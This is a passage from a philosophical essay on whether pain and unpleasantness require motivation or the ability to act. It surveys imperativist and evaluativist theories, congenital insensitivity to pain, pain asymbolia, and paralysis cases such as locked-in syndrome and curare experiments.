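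Other pains prompt actions that do not fit the formula. On Klein's account, a cramp in the thigh is a command to stop tensing the muscle, so a cramp in the bowel should be a command to stop tensing the bowel, which nobody can do at will. People with bowel cramps instead curl up, rub the abdomen or warm it, and infants scream, which brings an adult to help. A headache should likewise be a command to keep pressure off the head, yet people often massage their temples. Migraine sufferers tend to keep still and avoid light and noise, while people with cluster headaches become restless.

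Klein could class these pains as malfunctions of a system that usually works, as he does with phantom pain. Coninx finds this implausible because headaches and bowel pains are so common and pain does so much harm by seizing attention and interrupting thought. She also denies that these pains are useless. Curling up and keeping warm ease cramps, but they are not the actions we would expect from Klein's formula.

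Her argument is a good reason not to define pain by any particular protective action, but it isn't evidence that pain can occur in someone with no inclination to act, because the people in her examples are all moved to do something. She also sets unpleasantness aside and asks only what distinguishes pain from other experiences. A theory that links unpleasantness to a wish to end the experience, by whatever means, is consistent with everything she says about headaches.

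### Commands to end the experience

Barlassina and Hayward defend a theory of this kind, which they call reflexive imperativism. They propose that an experience is unpleasant because it includes a command to have less of that experience, or pleasant because it includes a command to have more of it. On their view, one component of the pain of a scalded hand represents a burning disturbance in the hand, and the other is the command "Less of this experience!", which applies to the whole experience, including the command itself.

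Barlassina and Hayward reach this view through problems with the idea that unpleasant feelings are commands about the body. A bad toothache makes people want to be rid of the toothache, so they take painkillers or try to think about something else, neither of which repairs the tooth. Other unpleasant experiences do not seem to concern the body at all. In Barlassina and Hayward's example, Alice is depressed and has spent the whole day in bed. She wants not to feel miserable, but she does not want to do anything else. Martínez could say that her misery is the command "Don't do anything!" Barlassina and Hayward reply that misery involves a general loss of urges, rather than a stronger urge to keep still on top of the ordinary ones.

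They also reject Klein's suggestion that suffering is a second state directed at the pain. If the second state is what feels bad, it commands us to get rid of the wrong thing, a sensation that does not itself feel bad. If instead the command makes the sensation feel bad, and a command to have more of a sensation makes it feel good, then smokers who crave the feeling of smoke in the throat while having it should enjoy it, but smokers know that they often don't.

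Unpleasantness may also occur with no other sensation to target. In 1999, Ploner and colleagues described a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged brain areas that process bodily sensation. When they heated his skin with a laser, his right hand hurt at 200 millijoules, but his left did not hurt even at 600. From 350 millijoules upwards, however, the laser on his left hand gave him a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid. He could not say where it was or what it was like, and he rejected suggested words such as "warm", "burning" and "pinprick-like". Barlassina and Hayward take his experience to have consisted only of the command. He is only one patient, and because he wanted to avoid the feeling, his case cannot show whether unpleasantness can occur without wanting.

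A person can follow a command to have less of an experience without being able to move. Distraction can be enough, and Penner tried this by singing silently. The attempt need not succeed. Barlassina and Hayward describe the motivational force of an unpleasant experience as a disposition, which a stronger motive may outweigh, as when a marathon runner keeps going in spite of the pain. Their theory rules out an unpleasant experience with no power at all to make its subject want less of it. On their theory, sentience therefore requires at least a disposition to want something, but not planning, bodily skill or control over one's thoughts.

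Martínez thinks Barlassina and Hayward have mistaken a common reaction to pain, trying to get rid of it, for part of the pain. He holds that an unpleasant pain puts pressure on people to deal with damage to the body, whether or not they can. When they can do nothing more, the pain is like spam, and they have good reason to silence it. Barlassina and Hayward object that people with toothache reach for painkillers at once, without first finding out whether they can do anything more for the tooth. Martínez answers that people are just as quick to avoid the sight of things they fear. In one study, people with a spider phobia spent less time looking at pictures of spiders than other people did, but no psychologist concludes that seeing a spider is a command to stop seeing it. Martínez adds that not everyone in pain tries first to get rid of it, and that anxious patients do so more often.

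The comparison with phobia is only partly convincing. Many people can look at a spider calmly, so something other than the sight of it must make the phobic person look away. It is harder to believe that people would not mind agony if they were less anxious.

Martínez also doubts that evolution could have produced a state whose function is to end itself. He compares such a state to a machine, invented by Marvin Minsky and built by Claude Shannon, whose only function was to switch itself off after someone switched it on. Ending a pain helps an animal survive only if the animal looks after its body as a result, so he concludes that the pain's function, and therefore the content of the command, concerns the body.

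### Pain as a perception of something bad

David Bain rejects both versions of imperativism. In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012) he defends evaluativism, on which an unpleasant pain represents a disturbance at some location in the body and also represents that disturbance as bad for the person. On this view, an unpleasant pain is a kind of perception and, like seeming to see a red cube, can be accurate or inaccurate.

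Bain objects that treating pain as a command does not make clear why pain gives us a reason to act. When someone steps into a scalding bath, the pain is a good reason to lift the foot and makes lifting it seem sensible to the bather, whereas a reflex would only cause the movement. Bain borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he believes is off, though he expects no pleasure from doing so and sees nothing good in it. His disposition explains what causes him to turn the knob, but even someone who knows about it cannot see the point of turning it. Bain thinks the same is true of someone who merely receives a command. If a part of the brain issues the order "Lift your foot!", it is not clear why the bather has any reason to comply.

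Imperativists use the idea of a command to explain why pain is unpleasant. They would be assuming that unpleasantness if they compared pain to an order shouted so loudly that people obey it to stop their ears hurting. A better argument is that people have reason to obey pain's commands because doing so usually protects their bodies. But Bain imagines an evil genius who rewires a person's brain so that injuries never hurt and a lover's gentle caresses are agonizing. The victim knows that the caresses are harmless and that obeying the commands gives no protection, but still has an excellent reason to stop the caresses. Similarly, someone who cannot get a foot out of hot water has good reason to take a painkiller, although the pill ends the command without the person obeying it.

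Barlassina and Hayward later published reflexive imperativism, the theory that an unpleasant experience is only an order to have less of that experience. This theory can handle the painkiller example, because taking the pill obeys the order. It still has trouble with the radio example, since it is unclear why receiving such an order would be so bad.

Bain acknowledges that evaluativism faces a similar question. If pain informs people that something is wrong with a foot, it is unclear why they should take a painkiller, which removes the information without treating the foot. An amputee with phantom pain already knows that the information is false. Bain answers by comparing pain with grief and fear. In grief, a death seems terrible to the mourner, and being in that state is itself bad for the mourner. Someone with a phobia suffers at the sight of a spider while knowing that it is harmless.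 Likewise, it could be bad in itself for a person's body to seem to be in a bad state, even if the person knows that it is not. These comparisons make the proposal seem more natural, but a reader who doubts that a representation could hurt will probably have the same doubt about representations in fear.

Bain treats pain as a perception of bodily trouble rather than a command. Phantom pain is then a false perception, and perceiving trouble in the kidney does not imply any control over it. Bain holds that unpleasant pain motivates people by itself, without a further desire, but he allows that a sufferer may stay still. The person may have no idea what would help, may have a pain that motivates keeping still, or may have a stronger motive for not moving. In all three cases the sufferer still has some motivation. If a pain does not motivate at all, as seems to be the case for people with asymbolia,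 Bain says that it is not unpleasant.

What else evaluativism requires depends on what it means for a bodily state to be bad for someone. Bain mentions two answers without choosing between them. The first is that the state is liable to impair how the body works. The second adds that the person must care about how their body works, so a creature that cared about nothing could not have an unpleasant pain. Even on the first answer, a creature could not have an unpleasant pain without some motivation if Bain is right that perceiving the badness is itself motivating.

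### Why feeling might have evolved

Barlassina and Hayward suggest that feelings became useful when animals could no longer rely on fixed responses. An animal with a twisted ankle finds that walking normally hurts, so it changes its gait until it settles on the least unpleasant way of walking. Later it may find that it feels better in the morning if it sleeps in a certain position. Such feelings guide learning without specifying any particular movement. Their *Loopy regulations* (2019) illustrates the same loop with coffee, where the pleasure of one sip motivates another, which brings more pleasure.

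The psychologist Stan Klein (not the Colin Klein of imperativism) gives flexible action a larger role. In *Going Out of My Head*, Klein, Nguyen and Zhang (2023) try to explain the origin of consciousness in general, which they call "sentience". They compare the earliest vertebrates to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a floor and steers around obstacles without being aware of anything. Competition for food, mates and territory then grew during the Cambrian explosion, a burst of animal evolution that began about 545 million years ago. Natural selection favoured animals that could choose what to do and correct an action before completing it. They argue that such an animal must experience a world outside itself and tell the objects in it apart by properties it consciously registers, such as the colour of an apple.

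Stan Klein and colleagues concede that unconscious brain activity might produce, or at least imitate, the same behaviour. They call agency without consciousness a contradiction in terms, but this follows from how they define agency. Their definition does not rule out natural selection favouring an animal that behaved just as flexibly and felt nothing.

Nicholas Humphrey, also a psychologist, thinks feeling evolved later. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), he argues that animals were sharing information widely within the brain long before any animal felt sensations. His model for thinking without feeling is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Stan Klein and colleagues describe one such patient, who located things on a screen more accurately than chance when researchers told him to guess.

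Humphrey traces sensation to bodily responses that became internal. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it can keep a copy, called an efference copy. *Pondering “consciousness”* (Harnad, 2025) summarises Humphrey's proposal as saying that experience evolved because internalised copies of this kind make things matter to the animal.

Harnad, a cognitive scientist who wrote most of his piece with ChatGPT, objects that accounts like Humphrey's explain what animals can do but assume that they feel something while doing it. An animal may need to detect an injury, learn from it and change course, but this does not explain why it should feel the injury. If "mattering" means only that an event changes what the animal does next, an event can matter to a creature that feels nothing. Harnad makes the same objection to theories that appeal to flexible learning, social coordination or memory.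 The objection also applies to the twisted ankle example, since an animal could keep a running score of damage and adjust its gait to lower the score without feeling anything.

This is a strong objection to inferring from an animal's flexible behaviour that it must feel something. It is a weaker objection to the historical claim. Harnad accepts that feeling surely has a role in learning and decision-making. Natural selection works with whatever variants arise, so our ancestors may have come to control their behaviour through feeling even if an unfelt mechanism would have worked equally well. It is hard to establish whether they did, because mental processes don't fossilise.

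### What an origin in action implies

Even if pain exists because ancestors who felt it acted on it, a person today need not be able to act in order to feel it. Colour vision may have spread among primates because it helped them find ripe fruit, but a man who has lost the use of his arms still sees the fruit as red. Selection explains why he has colour vision, but whether it still works depends on the condition of his visual system, which losing the use of his arms has not damaged.

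Humphrey proposes that sensation comes from the control of movement but takes place inside the brain. A muscle relaxant stops the muscles from responding to commands, but it need not affect the brain's copies of those commands. A patient paralysed by the drug could therefore have everything the proposal requires for feeling.

Teleofunctional theories make present feeling depend on past action, because they classify a mental state by what it evolved to do. Barlassina and Hayward sketch a similar account of commands, without committing to it. On such an account, an individual could still feel pain after losing the ability to act, but not if its ancestors had never acted.

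If pain evolved to guide action, that may still help us judge which species feel it. Pain is a burden, and a species that could do nothing about its injuries would gain little from it. Colin Klein, quoted by Coninx, similarly says that it makes little sense for an organism to have a sensation of a state it can do nothing about. Stan Klein and colleagues treat the ability to move around and a central nervous system as the two features essential to the development of consciousness, and they contrast vertebrates with animals that stay in one place, such as corals. If they are right, we have some reason to doubt that corals feel pain, but that reason doesn't apply to paralysed people, who inherited a pain system from ancestors who could move away from what hurt them.

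## People who feel no pain and people who do not mind it

### Congenital insensitivity to pain

People who have never felt pain get hurt far more often than others, as we would expect if pain evolved to make animals look after their bodies. Doctors knew of one ten-year-old boy for street performances in which he pushed knives through his arms and walked on burning coals without feeling pain. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a house roof, before researchers could examine him.

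*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children with similar histories, aged 4 to 14, from three families originating in northern Pakistan. None had ever felt pain in any part of the body. All had badly bitten their lips or tongues in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had a broken bone or a bone infection that adults noticed only when the child limped or stopped using a limb. Yet the children could feel touch, pressure, tickling, warmth and cold, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered them of normal intelligence. When the researchers squeezed a child's Achilles tendon or pressed a thumbnail hard into a fingertip, the child felt it but did not find it painful or unpleasant. The older children had learned what hurts other people and acted as if in pain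 after football tackles.

All six had inherited a faulty copy of the gene SCN9A from each parent. The gene carries the instructions for Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells. Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses, which begin when sodium rushes in. Nav1.7 is especially plentiful in the cells that respond to injury, and researchers think it amplifies small changes in voltage, making a pinch or a burn more likely to set off a pulse. Cox and colleagues put normal and mutated copies of the gene into human kidney cells and measured the current. The normal gene produced a current more than a hundred times the background level, while the mutated copies produced almost none. The street performer probably had the same condition, because his mother carried one of the three mutations.

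Researchers still disagree about where the pain signal stops. McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, inserted fine electrodes into the nerves of three adults with the condition and recorded from 38 C-fibres, a thin type that includes many of the fibres that respond to injury. None of the 38 had the electrical profile of a pain fibre. The outer layer of the patients' skin also contained fewer nerve endings than normal, and some samples contained none. This evidence suggests the patients have lost most of the working nerve fibres that would start the signal.

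MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues (2021) report in *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans* that after they deleted the gene from the sensory nerve cells of mice, the cells still fired about as much as usual when a paw was heated, but passed less of the signal on in the spinal cord. It took about three times the usual current to make them release any glutamate, the chemical that carries the signal to the next cell. The body's own opioids seem to be responsible, because their effect increases when the channel is missing, and naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, brought glutamate release back to normal. Naloxone also made two of the three people the group tested more sensitive to painful heat.

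Both mechanisms may operate in the same person. Either way, the signal fails in the nerve or at its first connection in the spinal cord, so little or none of it reaches the brain. Cox and colleagues could not rule out a further fault in the brain, where small amounts of Nav1.7 also occur, but some evidence suggests that the brain can still produce pain. *Case Report*, an article on neuropathic pain, describes a 37-year-old woman with the condition who had burns, fractures and tongue injuries as a child. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she readily called pain and that had features typical of pain from nerve damage. She had no earlier pain to compare them with, but if she was using the word correctly, she had always been capable of pain and had lacked only the usual signal.

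One of the men in MacDonald and colleagues' study feels a tingling instead of pain when something harmful touches him, and as a teenager he learned to use it to avoid injury. Above 42°C the tingling gets stronger as the temperature rises, but he never finds it unpleasant. A person can therefore notice harm through an experience and act on it without the experience feeling bad, at least if they already have other reasons to avoid injury.

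### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron feels almost no pain for a different reason. When she was 66, surgeons in Inverness, Scotland, removed a bone at the base of her thumb. This operation is usually very painful afterwards, but she took nothing stronger than paracetamol. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, describe her case without naming her. A year before the thumb operation, she rated her pain after a hip replacement 0 out of 10, except for a single 1 on the first evening. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh, and eating Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a brief "pleasant glow".

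An enzyme called FAAH normally breaks down anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gen​e that makes the enzyme less active. She is also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA near that gene, including the start of a stretch that Habib and colleagues named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four other people, and about three times as much of two related substances. The full effect seems to require both genetic changes, since her son, who is missing the same DNA but doesn't have the variant, is only partly insensitive to pain. Habib and colleagues had not established how the missing DNA affects the enzyme.

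Her condition affects more than pain. She scored as low as possible on questionnaires about anxiety and depression, and she says that she never panics and did not do so even in a recent road accident. She also often forgets words mid-sentence. Mice without the enzyme are also less sensitive to pain, less anxious and more forgetful, which makes it more likely that these traits have a single cause.

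Cameron is talkative, cheerful and active, and some of the children whom Cox and colleagues examined played football. These people are conscious, want things and do things to get them, so consciousness does not require pain. Sentience does not require it either, since Cameron has pleasant experiences. But we cannot learn from them whether pain could exist without action, because they act without feeling pain. To learn that, we would need someone who feels pain and has lost at least part of the usual response to it.

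### Pain asymbolia

Doctors have sometimes described people who feel no pain as "indifferent" to it, particularly when their nerves looked normal under a microscope. Cox and colleagues first gave the children this diagnosis but then dropped it, because a person has to feel pain to be indifferent to it. People with pain asymbolia seem to feel pain without minding it. The psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described the condition in 1928 in a patient with brain damage. Klein and Duval explain in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (2023) that in 1928 "asymbolia" meant a failure to connect words or sensations with their meaning. Schilder and Stengel proposed extending the term to pain.

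*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) quotes from the records of these early tests. In one, the patient laughed contentedly, jerked the hand slightly and said that it hurt, then smiled and stretched the hand out further towards the examiner. In 1937, Stengel and another colleague described a patient who said of a similar test, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, examined six more patients, five with strokes and one with a bleed in the brain after an injury. They accepted only alert, cooperative patients who could still perceive pain. They pricked and pinched the patients, applied heat, squeezed their calf muscles and gestured as if to slap them or stick needles in their eyes. None of the patients pulled away or grimaced, some laughed, and none became angry with the examiners. Five of the six also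 ignored spoken threats. The patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and some were seriously injured outside the laboratory.

Berthier and colleagues gave three of these patients electric shocks of increasing strength and asked them to say when the shocks became painful and when they became intolerable. On average, the patients called the shocks painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. But the gap between "painful" and "intolerable" was more than six times as large in the patients. This suggests that they could detect pain about as well as other people but minded it far less, although the groups were too small to rule out some loss of sensation.

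*Pains that Don't Hurt*, by the philosopher David Bain (2014), collects other details from the case reports. Like other people, the patients sweated and had faster heartbeats in response to painful stimuli. Some harmed themselves, for instance by putting their fingers in a flame or pushing objects into their eyelids. One man recognised the horn of an oncoming lorry but did not get out of the way, and the lorry nearly ran him over. Yet Schilder and Stengel's patient still drank when thirsty, and there is evidence that patients could feel some negative emotions. The patients therefore did not lack agency or appetite in general, but if they felt pain, they felt it without the usual urge to do anything about it.

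### Pain without its unpleasantness

The Serbian philosopher Nikola Grahek made these patients famous in philosophy with his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. According to Klein and Duval, he argued that in asymbolia, brain damage stops the sensory part of pain from combining with the emotional part that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act. Grahek called what remains a "blunt, fleshless, inert sensation". He thought it was still pain but served no biological purpose.

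If Grahek is right, pain does not have to motivate, which would be a problem for the view that every pain is an effective command to protect the body. Someone could still hold that only the unpleasantness of pain motivates, because people with asymbolia have supposedly lost both the unpleasantness and the motivation. Asymbolia would then be an example of conscious experience without an urge to act, but not of suffering without one.

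Bain objects that Grahek's explanation, an absence of unpleasantness, would explain why the patients let people prick them, but not why one of them ignored a lorry. People with congenital insensitivity to pain feel no unpleasant pain either, yet they try to avoid injury, though they find it difficult. Grahek suggested that the damage might prevent patients from attaching emotional significance to anything threatening that they see or hear. Bain replies that this would not explain their indifference to spoken warnings. A person who believes a warning that someone is about to injure them has reason to move, whatever they feel on hearing it.

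It seems unlikely that the patients' pains were as unpleasant as anyone's and the patients were simply tough. One of them did say that he was used to pain after a lifetime of manual labour, but tough people usually still wince or pull away from an unexpected jab, and they do not ordinarily say that an unpleasant pain isn't unpleasant. Toughness also would not explain why a patient would ignore a lorry.

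### Patients who no longer care about their bodies

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Colin Klein (2015) starts from the patients' indifference to lorries and needles. He argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. On his account, they no longer see what is bad about a cut or a burn, so they have no reason to avoid one, whether they feel it, see it coming or hear about it in advance. He therefore takes asymbolia as evidence about how people relate to their pains, not about what pain is.

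Klein thinks Grahek was wrong to treat asymbolia as a clear counterexample to the view that pains by their nature motivate. On Klein's command theory, people with asymbolia still receive the body's orders. Griffith and Kind report that he compares them to someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" without realising that the order is meant for them. The order is as forceful as ever, but it doesn't affect that listener. If Klein is right, a pain can leave a person completely unmoved, but only when something is wrong with their concern for their own body.

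Klein connects asymbolia with depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves. Klein and Duval found similar reports in French psychiatry from before and around the time of Schilder and Stengel's work. Pierre Janet described a patient who said that an injury was painful and that the arm felt like withdrawing, but that it was "a pain that did not reach the soul". In 1907 the psychiatrist Paul Sollier wrote of a woman who felt pinpricks as if someone were doing them to another person. These reports fit Klein's proposal well, but Janet's patient still noticed an urge to withdraw, and Berthier and colleagues saw no sign of one in their patients with asymbolia.

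If the patients' pains are unpleasant on Klein's account, asymbolia is a case of suffering that does not move the sufferer at all, which would be strong evidence that sentience does not require motivation. Bain interprets Klein this way and argues that the view is implausible. The patients said that the pain did not bother them, and they did not grimace or get angry with the people hurting them. It is also unclear why a person would have to care about their body to want an unpleasant pain to stop. Bain's *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates this with allodynia, a condition in which a light touch causes agony. People with allodynia pull away from touches they know to be harmless, so they seem to be avoiding the pain and not any damage.

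The allodynia example is not decisive, because people with allodynia do care about their bodies, and Klein thinks this care operates before any reflection on what is harmful. Klein could also use his distinction between pain and suffering to say that asymbolia patients have pain but do not suffer from it. That would fit what the patients said much better, but asymbolia would then no longer be evidence of suffering without motivation.

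### Bain's combined account

Bain accepts Klein's suggestion that asymbolia patients do not care about their bodies, but uses it to explain why their pains are not unpleasant. On his evaluativist theory, an unpleasant pain represents damage to the body as bad for the person. He argues that damage can seem bad to someone only if they care about what is damaged. He compares pain with fear. Two people may both see that a falling rock will break a vase, but only one who cares about the vase will be afraid for it. Similarly, an asymbolia patient can feel a pin damaging their finger without the damage seeming bad to them.

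On this account, the patients ignore the lorry because they do not care about their bodies. For the same reason, pricks do not hurt them in the ordinary sense, so they let people prick them. Bain concludes that pain need not motivate, but he still holds that unpleasant pain always does. He adds that anyone who reserves the word "pain" for unpleasant experiences can say instead that the patients have a neutral experience similar enough to pain for them to call it that.

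Frédérique de Vignemont raises a problem for both Bain and Klein. Some people with brain damage feel that one of their limbs does not belong to them. They seem not to care about the limb, since they may be disgusted by it, stay calm when someone threatens it, or even injure it. Yet they sometimes feel unpleasant pain in it. In *When Pain Isn't Painful*, Bain admits that his account seems to predict the opposite. In *Pain, care, and the body*, Klein replies that such examples are weak objections, and that pain and care are still linked if we understand the link properly. One possible answer is that someone can feel disgust or hostility toward a limb and still care about it. Bain similarly says that people who hate how their bodies look may still care about their bodies.

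Thirst is another difficulty for the view that a feeling is unpleasant only because the person cares about their body. Someone who did not care should not be bothered by thirst, but Schilder and Stengel's patient was thirsty and drank. Bain suggests that there may be two kinds of care, one for keeping the body undamaged and one for meeting its needs, and that asymbolia patients have lost only the first. He offers no independent evidence for this division, but if the case reports are accurate, something like it must be true, because the patients avoided thirst and did not avoid injury.

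Using asymbolia to support the claim that unpleasantness always motivates may also be circular. Much of the evidence that the patients' pains were not unpleasant is that the patients did nothing about them. But treating inaction as proof that a pain is not unpleasant assumes that unpleasant pain motivates. To avoid this assumption, Bain has to rely mainly on what the patients said.

### Whether the patients felt pain at all

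Griffith and Kind argue that the patients' reports are too inconsistent to rely on. When Schilder and Stengel pricked their patient's left hand and asked whether it hurt, she answered, "Well it hurts, but I don't know what that really is." She then touched her chest and suggested that her heart might be hurting. The question was leading, and it isn't clear that a patient who feels a pinprick to the hand as pain in her chest perceives pain normally. In a later study by the same psychiatrists, two of ten patients remembered the examiners inflicting pain but said that they had not felt it. In 1948 Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman reported two patients who repeatedly denied that a pin hurt, even when it drew blood.

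Many of the patients also had trouble with language. Six of the ten patients in Schilder and Stengel's later study had sensory aphasia, which impairs the understanding of speech, and five recovered from asymbolia as their aphasia improved. Other patients could hear words without understanding them. If a patient may not understand the question "Does it hurt?", their answer is poor evidence about what they feel.

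Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom with several causes, not a single condition. They compare it with muteness. One person may be mute because surgeons removed the larynx, and another because brain damage destroyed the ability to use language, and we would not expect the two to have the same experience. Similarly, one patient with asymbolia may feel pain and be indifferent to it, another may feel something unlike pain, and a third may no longer understand what pain is.

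Their evidence weakens the case for asymbolia but does not refute it. Strokes often damage neighbouring brain areas that have different functions, so a patient can easily lose two unrelated abilities at once. Klein and Duval explain that this is why neuropsychologists traditionally give more weight to a patient who has one problem without the other. Griffith and Kind accept that a few patients, including some of Rubins and Friedman's, had asymbolia with little or no sign of a language problem. We should also expect confused descriptions from people whose pains have become very different from the ones they remember.

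The patients who always denied feeling pain may have had a different condition. Bain counts people as having asymbolia only if they say they feel pain. This is reasonable, since a person who feels no pain cannot be indifferent to it, but it makes an already small group of patients smaller. He therefore concludes only that if a condition like the one in the textbook description exists, we should understand it as he proposes.

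Griffith and Kind also argue that Grahek contradicts himself, because he claims that pain is essentially complex, that what asymbolia patients feel is not complex, and that it is pain. If the bare sensation is enough to make the patients' experience a pain, the other parts don't seem essential to anyone's pain. Griffith and Kind acknowledge that this argument works only against people who think all pains must share certain features. Grahek's defenders can give up that assumption. Pains might typically be unpleasant in the same way that cats typically have four legs, even though a cat that loses one is still a cat.

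If Griffith and Kind are right, we can infer nothing from asymbolia about whether pain must motivate. Their scepticism would help people who think it must, because Klein has called asymbolia perhaps the cleanest apparent counterexample to that view. As far as the old reports can be trusted, at least a few patients probably felt something they recognised as pain and did not mind it. But the reports are not good enough to establish that the experience was just like ordinary pain with one part removed.

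### Morphine and lobotomy

Before Grahek's book, philosophers often used morphine as an example of pain without suffering. Some patients given a large dose say they still have the pain but no longer care about it. Such reports are much more common than asymbolia, and the patients usually have no brain damage that would prevent them from understanding questions about their pain. Klein thinks these patients resemble people with asymbolia, and takes both as evidence that people can become detached from their pain in various ways.

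Klein and Duval warn that a strong opiate does not make people better at describing their own experience. The effect is also difficult to study because it wears off. A patient who says "I don't care about it" might mean that the pain is no longer unpleasant, that it is unpleasant but not worrying, or that it is much weaker. Only the first would be pain without unpleasantness. The patient's stillness does not show which is meant, because morphine can make people drowsy and less inclined to act.

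Surgeons once treated severe chronic pain by lobotomy, cutting connections in the front of the brain. Some of these patients said the pain was still there but did not bother them. But they still winced and pulled away when pricked with a pin. Bain infers that the operation reduced their anxiety about what the pain meant or how bad it might become, and that the pain itself stayed unpleasant. If so, these patients are not an example of pain without motivation. Their case also suggests a way to interpret morphine patients. If the drug has removed only their worry, they should still react to a sudden pinprick, provided they are awake enough.

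### Unpleasantness without a located pain

Grahek wanted to show that the sensory and emotional parts of pain can each occur alone. He offered asymbolia as his example of the sensation without the unpleasantness. For unpleasantness without the sensation, he relied on the stroke patient whom Ploner and colleagues described in 1999. The man found the heat of a laser unpleasant but could not locate or describe the feeling.

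Critics think the man may have had an ordinary pain he could not locate. People often find it hard to say exactly where a stomach ache is, but they are still in pain. He rejected the descriptions the researchers offered, which suggests that more than the location was missing. But a person can have a sensation that fits none of the words on a list, especially after damage to the parts of the brain that process touch and pain. Because there is only one patient and the interpretation is disputed, the case is much weaker evidence for a double dissociation than Grahek needed.

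Even if we accept both of Grahek's examples, they separate unpleasantness only from the sensation of pain, not from motivation. People with asymbolia apparently felt neither unpleasantness nor the wish to avoid something, while the man with the stroke apparently felt both.

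## People who cannot move

Someone with locked-in syndrome may badly want to pull a hand away from a needle but be unable to, whereas people with pain asymbolia can pull the hand away but seem to see no need to.

### Locked-in syndrome

The nerve fibres that carry signals from the brain to the muscles run in bundles through the brainstem, the stalk between the brain and the spinal cord. In the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, these bundles lie close together near the front. A stroke there, often from a clot in the artery that feeds the pons, can interrupt nearly all of them at once, leaving the person unable to move their limbs, face or tongue. The fibres that carry touch and pain from the body lie further back, as does much of the network that keeps people awake, so a stroke limited to the front of the pons largely spares both. The signals for looking up and down and raising the eyelids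 branch off higher up, in the midbrain, so most patients keep these movements. They can use them to answer yes or no, or to choose letters while someone recites the alphabet.

Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, had a stroke of this kind in 1995. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking his left eyelid. Near the start he complains that his heels hurt. He took his food through a tube, and he entertained himself by imagining that he was eating dishes he had loved. He wrote that being able to swallow his own saliva would make him the happiest man in the world. Before each dictation he composed the text in his head, revised it and learned it by heart. He could barely move, but he still had pain, appetite and the ability to plan.

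Bauby described his condition unusually well, and few other patients have described theirs. According to *Phenomenology of the Locked-In Syndrome* (Marta Prieto and Vidal, 2018), nobody has systematic knowledge of how people with the syndrome experience it. In the best-known survey, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) questioned members of a French association for patients. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their quality of life, 47 rated themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. The unhappy ones were more likely to be anxious and to be dissatisfied with how they got about and spent their free time. About 7% of respondents wished for euthanasia. The researchers had invited 168 people, and happy members may have been more likely to reply, so the true share of happy patients could well be lower. The exact share hardly matters to the question of sentience, because miserable and contented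 patients both have experiences with valence.

### Volunteers paralysed while awake

Muscle relaxants such as curare act further down the same route. They block the signal where nerve meets muscle and don't affect the brain's own pathways, but in the 1940s anaesthetists were not sure of this. *Episode 46* of Curious Clinicians, a podcast by American physicians, recounts that some believed curare also sedated people, and a few were operating on patients who had received curare with only a local anaesthetic or none. The American anaesthetist Scott Smith decided to test this by having colleagues paralyse him.

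The infusion began at 2:11 pm on 10 January 1946. By 2:20 Smith could not speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he could not open his eyes or breathe for himself, but he was still answering questions correctly with these signals, and he felt pain when his colleagues tested for it. He then lost all voluntary movement. His colleagues put a tube into his windpipe at 2:45 and began to reverse the drug six minutes later. Smith and his colleagues published the result in 1947 as *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine*.

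Smith could still signal during the pain test, so it shows that he felt pain when he was nearly, but not totally, paralysed. The evidence that he was conscious during the minutes of total paralysis is his memory of them. In an interview thirty years later, he said he had felt as if he were drowning and "would give anything to be able to take one deep breath". His memory may have become less accurate in that time, but he would have had no such panic to remember if he had been unconscious.

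Later experimenters found a way to question people while they were paralysed. They inflate a cuff around one arm before giving the drug, which keeps the drug out of the forearm and leaves the hand free to signal. George Topulos, Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett reported in 1993 that their paralysed volunteers answered promptly, worked through a questionnaire with many branches, and corrected the experimenter when he misunderstood them. The volunteers later recalled particular events in the room. Aizawa's *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* (2010) quotes this report to argue that thinking, unlike dancing, is possible during paralysis.

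The volunteers' one working hand left them a little bodily agency, but it is weak support for the view that experience depends on movement. They experienced sights, sounds and sensations that had nothing to do with that hand, and Smith had no free hand.

Breathlessness is a more interesting case than sight because it is a bodily urge, like hunger. In *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* (1993), Gandevia, Killian and colleagues tested whether the discomfort comes from straining chest muscles or from the chemical drive to breathe. They totally paralysed three fully conscious people and had them rate their discomfort as carbon dioxide built up in their blood. Banzett and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1990. In both, people felt short of air although no breathing muscle was contracting. The urge to breathe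 can therefore be intense in someone who cannot take a breath. But the brainstem was presumably still sending out commands to breathe, and we cannot tell from these experiments whether the feeling would persist if those commands stopped.

People can also still try to move under the drug. *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block* describes four volunteers who tried to move a hand after an injection had paralysed the forearm. A computer analysing signals from scalp electrodes distinguished the attempts from rest about four times in five, although the hand stayed still during both.

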